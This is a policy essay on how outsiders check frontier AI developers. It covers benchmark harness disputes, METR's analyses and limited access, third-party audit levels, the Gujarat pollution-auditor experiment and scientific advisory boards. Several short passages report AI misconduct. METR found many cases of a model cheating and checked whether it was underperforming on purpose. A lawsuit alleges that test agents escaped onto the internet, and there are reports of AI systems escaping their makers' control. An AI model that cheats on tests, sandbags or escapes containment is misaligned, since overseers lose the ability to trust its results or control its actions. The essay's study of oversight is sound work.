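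AI watchdogs have mostly had to work without such formal rights. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. ARC Prize and OpenAI had already disagreed about how the test should be set up. In ARC Prize's check, the model scored 100% with what the foundation calls a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

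With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter adds the memory features that OpenAI had asked for, including past reasoning in a form that the foundation can't read. Under the ARC Prize testing policy, the standard harness is used to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter is used to measure how well a model does with its developer's own software. The policy requires a clear label on each result.

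| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |

With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and about 20 points higher than Google's model, but lower than Anthropic's. The 100% score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had the best model for these games under equal conditions. The adapter scores alone would also suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra had barely improved on its predecessor and that Google's model was almost level with it.

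The adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's scores at all six levels of reasoning effort in ARC Prize's earlier tests. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, and every score with the adapter was at least 96.7%. On games that the model solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Memory seems to have been the main obstacle, which supports OpenAI's complaint that the official set-up was holding its models back.

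In July 2026, OpenAI objected when its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it used a standard set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it was reporting the standard score alongside the kind OpenAI preferred. This looks more like a good correction than giving in to a powerful company, because the foundation kept the stricter test and still published the less flattering score.

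ARC Prize's control over its own test gives it authority only on a narrow question, because a puzzle score doesn't measure whether a model is reliable or safe. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were already complaining about faults in GPT-6.2 Astra when it got its perfect score.

### METR and OpenAI's loss data

METR had much less control when it analysed pretraining figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To measure progress, a developer tests the model on text kept out of the training data and records the probability p that the model assigns to each correct next token. The average of −ln(p) is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would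 have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

OpenAI released this number for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to METR's version of the data, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

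The calculation is simple, but the cause of the break is disputed. The pseudonymous critic gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that largely public information explains it. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up after a long delay, so extending it into the future would be a mistake. The critic doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline for judging other explanations.

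That seems a fair criticism. The steep part of the line covers less than a year, and one company's delayed project could account for much of it. The measurements also have problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which affects a score averaged over tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape was a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of text was small.

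Even a perfect loss curve would miss much of the progress made in later stages of training. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from those stages. On 5 December, METR published a follow-up note on why the loss data showed a break when two broader measures of ability, ECI and MCI, did not. Its tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

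METR could examine what the numbers might mean, but it could not check whether OpenAI had measured them correctly without the untuned models and the private code. A second developer's data can at least help test the explanations. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If other companies show no similar break, the theory that OpenAI was catching up becomes more plausible.

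### Access on the company's terms

METR has sometimes seen much more. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested the model and had another AI system review its reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This was a real check, but it relied partly on OpenAI's own answers.

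In autumn 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust. But METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't propose a better one without seeing it.

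METR can also examine developers' claims without any special access. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding tools had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, but much less than eight times. METR also found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed a widely used programming test. Both analyses appear in METR's *Notes*, where it publishes rougher work.

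### A missing risk assessment

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a campaigning watchdog, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model. Fortune reported the accusation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking such a commitment can also break the law.

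Anyone can check this accusation by looking for the promised document, without access to a model or a leak from staff. People could still dispute exactly what OpenAI had promised, for which models and by when, and the accusation alone does not establish a violation. But the case shows why specific public commitments are useful. A campaigner can check a promise to publish an assessment much more easily than a promise to "take safety seriously".

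Commitments about what happens inside a company are much harder to check. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while agents in those tests were escaping onto the internet. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If the allegations are right, a victim discovered that the assurance was false before any watchdog did.

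### Unelected, partisan and close to the industry

Critics can reasonably object that nobody elected METR or the Midas Project to speak for the public. This objection is serious if a group gets the power to sue or a seat in negotiations, as tripartism proposes, but weaker if the group only publishes evidence, because officials can reject it.

Partisanship is a more serious problem for advocates than for testers, since an advocate's job is to take a side. Even the electricity advocates helped households relative to other customers, which is not quite the same as helping everyone. "The public" would be even harder to define in AI, because some people want cheap and capable models as soon as possible and others want developers to slow down. A legislature that created an AI advocate would have to decide whom the advocate represented, and a later legislature might decide differently.

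Testing groups also draw on the same small pool of people as the developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's analysis of the loss data, publicly welcomed OpenAI's decision to release it, but that is hardly evidence of bias, and METR was willing to reveal how much Anthropic had redacted. A greater danger than friendship with developers may be that people in this circle often expect AI to advance very quickly, which could make them too ready to see an acceleration in a short stretch of data.

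Wider recruiting, conflict-of-interest rules, and stable funding that developers don't control would all help. It also helps when outsiders can challenge an assessment, even if they have no formal role. An anonymous forum user could challenge METR's reading of the loss data because OpenAI had published the numbers. Nobody could do the same for the Anthropic assessment, where the company had removed most of the important evidence.

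## The case for developers' own testing and hired auditors

A developer doesn't have to ask anyone for access to its own model. It can test early versions during training, switch the safeguards off, read the model's full reasoning, and repeat a test the next day if something goes wrong. Developers also employ most of the researchers able to evaluate a frontier model, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

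### Letting developers check themselves

Developers also have a reputation to protect. Business customers can leave a company whose safety claims prove false, and investors may too. Some developers have made costly decisions based on their own tests, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview off general release. An outside tester with a few weeks of access would struggle to know a model as well as its maker does.

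President Trump took this side in September 2026, when he asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary pact. His request followed reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. By November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

But concern for its reputation only restrains a company if someone can find out that it was wrong. A developer that rushes a release also keeps most of the profit from being early, while other companies share the damage from a disaster. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, set back the whole nuclear industry, including firms that had nothing to do with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) adds that managers can press safety teams to test less or approve a model sooner to meet a launch date.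 Even without pressure, colleagues with the same assumptions can miss the same problem.

Hatheway objects that a system which depends on a few executives' discretion isn't a safety system, and points to medicine as a field that doesn't rely on companies to evaluate their own risks. But the comparison supports developers' own testing more than Hatheway intends, because drug companies do conduct clinical trials, under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration established. Developers could likewise do most of the testing, provided that someone else sets the terms and can check the results. Those checks have to be rigorous, and Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case where regulators deferred too much to a company's self-certification.

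### Why hire private auditors?

External auditors could be private firms or non-profits. Supporters expect them to grow faster than a ministry, mostly because they can pay more. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most US government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. An audit firm has no such cap, and it can also hire a biologist for a single job and charge the developer for the work.

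Brundage and colleagues give the fullest version of the case. They argue that most governments can't build and keep enough expertise, or adapt quickly enough when models change. They also don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight, which is a good reason to use outside auditors even in a country with excellent officials. They still want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits.

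Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have an interest in the answer. The rapid growth they promise in private auditing has mostly not happened yet. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff. To catch up, private auditors would have to recruit from universities and work with accountants, law firms and cybersecurity companies.

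### What the auditors would see

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can still misjudge the overall risk. A developer might present its safest product while its staff use a more dangerous model internally, or loosen a filter the week after the audit. It might also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights where a thief could copy them and run the model without any of the audited safeguards.

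Auditors would therefore examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. A large block of unexplained computing time in the company's records might be an undisclosed training run, which no model test would reveal. Auditors would also test models without their safeguards, read release checklists and incident reports, and interview staff, including people outside the safety team. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

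A company could protect its secrets by having auditors work on its premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it, as financial auditors do. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditors had confirmed was fair.

The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost estimates are very rough.

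| Level | Length | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Ability to query several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Deeper access to key systems, decision records, interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
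| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

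At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, which is close to the problem that officials wanted to solve. At AAL-2, the next level up, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and can catch a company that published only its flattering results. Neither level would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive. Saying that a developer passed an audit therefore means very little without stating the level.

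Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and there are few good ones. Existing rules generally require a developer to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents, so a company could pass an honest audit by following a weak policy of its own.

### Where audits stand

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement starts in 2028. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to undergo independent external evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

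The White House is relying on a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no dates until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor, form internal safety-monitoring teams and announce a timeline for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

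The accord sets a deadline for hiring auditors but, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, none for finishing their work. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, which is an odd order because the auditor would presumably check those standards. The company will also write the standards itself. An auditor could still do useful work on these terms, but the hiring deadline alone doesn't guarantee it.

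### Research centres as assessors

The US government could instead use organisations it already funds. Federally funded research and development centres are private or university-run institutions that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of them as third-party assessors. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

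The proposal responds to Executive Order 14409, which sets up classified tests of models that developers volunteer for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and position to catch a mistake. The centres could provide a second opinion. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

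This would avoid the problem of developers paying their own assessors, but the centres may not be ready. In its proposal for a national AI laboratory, the Federation of American Scientists says the Software Engineering Institute's AI work concentrates on defence rather than the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. The Federation proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department that would be exempt from federal hiring rules. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, and a small one might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Either kind of centre would depend on the agency that sponsors it, so it would be more independent of developers than of the government.

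### When the company picks and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades, and Enron and Wirecard are its best-known failures.

Auditors' dependence on their clients could be a worse problem in AI because there are so few clients. In other fields, rules on independence often treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six accord companies, in equal amounts, would get about 17% of its income from each, which is above both thresholds.

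Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. They would require someone other than the developer to pay only at AAL-3 and above, so developers could still pay for the audits that can be done today.

The best evidence on whether this can be fixed comes from factories in India.

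### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

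Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The other plants kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

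- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

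Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors had reported that 7% of readings broke the legal limit, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

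Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at the others, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better firms joining the scheme. But the new rules didn't end false reporting, as auditors working under them still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

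About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules accounted for part of the average difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants risked the most from honest audits because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

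Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they couldn't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the researchers had not randomised that part. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. Random assignment does little good if the fee won't cover the measurements, nor does a generous fee help much if nobody checks the work.

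### Would it work for AI?

The experiment shows that how auditors are hired and paid can corrupt their reports, and that changing this can fix much of the damage, but it doesn't show that the same changes would work on six technology companies.

Re-checking is the hardest part to carry over to AI. Two honest AI auditors could get very different results because they chose different harnesses or token budgets, as AISI's cyber tests showed, whereas two teams measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet should get similar answers. If pay depended on matching the re-checker, auditors might learn to copy the re-checker's methods, including any mistakes. Developers also change their models often, so they would have to preserve the exact version the auditor tested.

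Random assignment would need more AI auditors than there are now. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. With only a handful of AI auditors, a random draw could send a team of cybersecurity specialists to assess biological weapons risk. A regulator could avoid this by drawing separately for each speciality once there were enough qualified teams.

Paying from a central pool looks much easier. By the estimates above, AAL-2 audits of all six accord companies would cost about $6 million a year or somewhat more, which is very little compared with the cost of training their models. Brundage and colleagues mention levies on the industry, pools run by regulators, and payment by insurers or business customers, but don't recommend any one of these. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, which is when the six companies are due to have hired auditors under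 the old arrangement.

### What the state still has to do

Even if the money came from somewhere else, a government could not hand the whole job to auditors, because it would need people who can decide which auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could pay more than the civil service, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, while the government would approve its standards. But Gujarat had accreditation long before the experiment, and its auditors still invented readings.

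A government would therefore also need people to repeat a sample of the work. In Gujarat, engineering colleges could do this because they had the same equipment as the auditors and never competed with them for work at these plants. AISI, CAISI or a federally funded research centre could do it for AI. They could test far fewer models than if they examined every release, but their staff would need to be just as skilled, because they would be looking for other experts' mistakes.

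Finally, the government needs someone who can assess the auditors' reports. Gujarat's regulator didn't trust the audits it received, so it came to treat reviewing them as a formality. Industry then sued to abolish the audits on the grounds that the regulator ignored them, but lost. An AI auditor might truthfully report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Unless an official knows to ask about the token budget and the safeguards, the government will be relying on the auditor's word instead of the developer's.

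## The case for independent advisory boards

Officials who can't judge an auditor's report could show it to an advisory board of outside experts. Board members usually read the evidence from the regulator's staff, the company and any auditors, question the people who produced it, and write an opinion on whether it supports the regulator's decision. Most boards don't run tests themselves.

### What a board adds to a good staff

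The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has had an independent advisory board for about 70 years. This board, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, has up to 15 members, who may each work at most 130 days a year. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) reports that its 12 members cost $836,000 in the 2023 fiscal year, or about $70,000 each. On similar terms, an AI regulator might get a few weeks a year from a leading researcher it could never hire full-time. But the committee also relied on the equivalent of 23 full-time federal staff, who cost almost $4 million, so a board is not a cheap substitute for employees.

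Board members also look at evidence differently from staff. The NRC's staff mostly check whether a design complies with each requirement, while the committee considers the safety of the whole reactor. In AI, a staff member might confirm that a model scored below the danger threshold on every required test, and a board member might ask why nobody had tried a larger token budget.

A board also creates a public record of disagreement. US law requires agencies to balance the membership of their advisory committees, open most meetings to the public, and keep detailed minutes that anyone can read (*The Federal Advisory Committee System*, 2011). An employee's objection can stay in a file, but when a board objects in public, journalists, legislators and judges will know about the warning even if the regulator goes ahead.

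### A warning that stayed secret

In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor in Michigan. The reactor committee told the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. At the time the committee's reports were internal.

Commissioner Thomas Murray told the agency's congressional oversight committee about the report. The agency would give Congress the report only if Congress kept it confidential, and refused to give Michigan's governor a copy. In August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to grant a conditional construction permit.

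Congress responded in 1957 with a law that made the committee permanent, required it to review every application for a commercial reactor, and made its reports public except for classified material. The agency had argued that advisers would be less candid if the public could read their reports, but congressional staff thought it unreasonable to assume experts would change their findings for that reason.

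The reactor committee handles secret information by closing all or part of some meetings. Over four recent fiscal years, about 55% of its meetings were fully open, 38% had an open part followed by a closed session on companies' proprietary information, and 7% were completely closed. Secrecy is a harder problem for AI, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one.

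### Choices that decide whether a board matters

Whoever appoints a board can fill it with people who will agree with them, so it helps if one body nominates the members and another confirms them. Fixed, staggered terms stop a new leader from replacing everyone at once, but only if the law also limits dismissals.

Conflict-of-interest rules for an AI board would have to cover shares and consulting fees as well as jobs, without excluding almost everyone who has trained a large model. Such rules don't guarantee a balanced board, because a dozen academics with no financial ties to developers could still share assumptions about how fast AI will advance.

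A board that only answers the regulator's questions may never hear about a problem the regulator would prefer to avoid. The board therefore needs the power to start its own inquiries and access to the documents they require. The regulator should also have to respond to the board's advice in writing. It could still reject the advice, but it would have to give a reason that other people could check.

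### The reactor committee's record

The reactor committee has most of these features. It reviews new reactor applications whether or not the NRC wants it to. When it recommends a change, staff publish a reply explaining what they will do or why they disagree, and the commissioners settle any dispute. Its main weakness is that those same commissioners appoint its members, who serve four-year terms (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2039*).

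The committee has influenced both reactor designs and national requirements. In 1959 it would not accept a novel reactor, the Piqua plant, without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1966 it said that emergency planning had received too little attention, and this criticism eventually led to minimum national requirements. In 2020 it concluded that NuScale's small reactor could operate safely but listed several potentially significant risks, which NuScale addressed in its next design.

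The committee reported that the NRC had fully adopted, or would fully adopt, about 85% of its recommendations from fiscal year 2023, and the rest in part. The design changes are better evidence of the committee's influence, because the 85% figure is its own count and a high rate could also mean that it mostly asked for things the staff were happy to do.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, complains that the reviews are lengthy and often repeat the staff's work. Bowen and colleagues found that the reviews took up about 3% of the total licensing time for eight combined construction and operating licences, and about 11% for two recent construction permits. These figures leave out the hours that applicants and NRC staff spent preparing for meetings, so the full burden is larger. Meserve used to chair the NRC and may be sympathetic to its committee, but the timings come from public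 licensing records.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to focus the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, and that the committee's chairman supported it.

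The tenth copy of an approved reactor shouldn't need a full review, but someone has to decide what counts as novel. A House bill would leave this to the NRC, according to *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Harshbarger's office. Bowen and colleagues want the advisory committee to decide, because the commissioners would probably rely on advice from staff who might not want their own work reviewed. An AI board would face the same problem with every release, since a developer could describe almost any new model as a minor update.

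### Why each party replaces the EPA's advisers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a Science Advisory Board, which advises on the science behind its major policies, and a separate Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to explain any important difference between a proposed air-quality standard and the committee's advice. Courts also give that advice a lot of weight. In Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a lawyer recalls saying that agreement with the committee was both necessary and sufficient for a rule to survive a legal challenge.

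This influence makes the boards worth controlling. In 2017 EPA head Scott Pruitt barred scientists with EPA grants from serving, arguing that they depended on the agency. Experts employed by industry could still serve. Courts rejected the policy in 2020. Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, dismissed clean-air committee members and dismantled panels that reviewed the science of air pollution, according to KUOW's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees*.

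The Biden administration replaced the members of both boards in 2021, saying it had to "reverse deficiencies" left by the first Trump administration. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed both boards, and the EPA said this would reverse their politicisation under Biden. Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* reported that some members had two or three years of their terms left, so fixed terms did not protect them.

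The agency took more than a year to appoint a new Science Advisory Board. Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*, noted that the board included a prominent critic of mainstream climate science and two people from the chemical company Chemours. The full list, in the EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026), is more mixed. Of the 36 members other than the chair, five work for Chemours, Dow, Corteva or an ExxonMobil company, and more than half have university posts.

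A company toxicologist may well know things that nobody else on the board knows. The bigger problem is that each party now replaces the whole board when it takes power. A lawyer at Foley Hoag suggests that courts might stop deferring to boards that change this often, and the agency could then ignore the boards with little consequence.

Advisory boards outside the EPA have also been affected. By July 2026 the Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees, according to *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (Riddle, 2026).

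### Votes on drugs and vaccines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks outside committees to vote on some new drugs and devices, but it doesn't have to follow them. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with the agency's decisions. The FDA went against the advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the outside experts.

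Pham-Kanter (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members of FDA drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company that made the drug were more likely to support it, especially if they served on that company's advisory board. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. This suggests that, on an AI board, a scientist who advises only one developer may be a greater concern than one who has worked with several.

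The FDA also chooses the questions its advisory committees vote on. In November 2020 it asked a committee whether one trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug on different grounds, the drug's effect on plaques in the brain, which the agency had not put to a vote. Three members resigned in protest, and their public opposition embarrassed the agency but didn't change its decision.

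In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed every member of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, accusing them of being too close to vaccine manufacturers. The committee recommends how to use vaccines, and doctors, schools and insurers rely on its advice. *CDC officials escorted from headquarters as chaos engulfs agency over director's ouster* (Stobbe, Seitz and Megerian, 2025) reports that his replacements included several vaccine sceptics. Kennedy also excluded several doctors' organisations that had long helped to form the recommendations.

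Conflicts of interest are a legitimate worry, as the FDA votes show. But enforcing a rule against them would have meant examining each member's ties and removing those who broke the rule. Kennedy instead dismissed everyone, which let him choose a whole new panel.

### Boards for AI

The European Union has given its advisory board the most formal role. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise national authorities and its own AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI developers. Companies can join a separate Advisory Forum, whose 174 members also come from universities and civil society (MLex, *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement*, 2026). Separating the two groups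 makes it easier to tell independent advice from a company's position.

The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", without being asked, if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. The office can then use its legal powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

Appointments are a weaker point, because the Commission selects the people who advise its own office, and their terms last only two years. Members who want to be reappointed may hesitate to criticise it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that every EU country must also have at least one expert and none may have more than three. These quotas spread influence across Europe but could exclude a better-qualified fourth candidate from one country. Even so, three of the 60 members are current academics at one Cambridge research centre, according to the University of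 Cambridge, which suggests how small the field is. The panel is only six months old, so it has no track record comparable to the reactor committee's.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has an advisory board, but outsiders know little about how it works. The institute's public profile describes the board's members as national security and machine learning leaders and names one, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It doesn't mention how long members serve, who appoints them, or whether they publish their advice. Such a board may help AISI choose better tests, but it can't do much to reassure people who suspect the institute of softening a report, because they can't see whether the board objected.

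The US Department of Homeland Security created a very different board in April 2024. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, along with academics, civil rights leaders and public officials. Wei and colleagues cite this board when warning that too many industry members on advisory councils could enable capture. The department had some reason to invite the executives, since it wanted advice on using AI safely in power grids and other critical infrastructure, but they would have been badly placed to judge their own companies' claims. In January 2025 the incoming administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees.

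The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them, so no single government controls the list. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel assesses existing research on AI in an annual report. It can't demand a developer's records, and regulators don't have to respond to it, so it is better suited to summarising public evidence than to checking a company's private claims.

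### A body that can only ask and report

None of these AI boards can demand evidence directly from a developer. *Guardians of Finance* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2012) proposed a body for the financial sector, the Sentinel, whose only power would be to demand evidence directly.

The three economists argue that American regulators helped cause the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 by keeping policies they knew were dangerous. The public and its representatives lacked the information and expertise to notice. In an interview with Baum (2012), Levine attributed the regulators' behaviour to unconscious bias rather than corruption, comparing them to referees, who tend to favour the home team without realising it. For financial regulators, the home crowd is the finance industry. Referees become less biased when they know their calls will be reviewed on video, and the Sentinel was meant to have the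 same effect on regulators.

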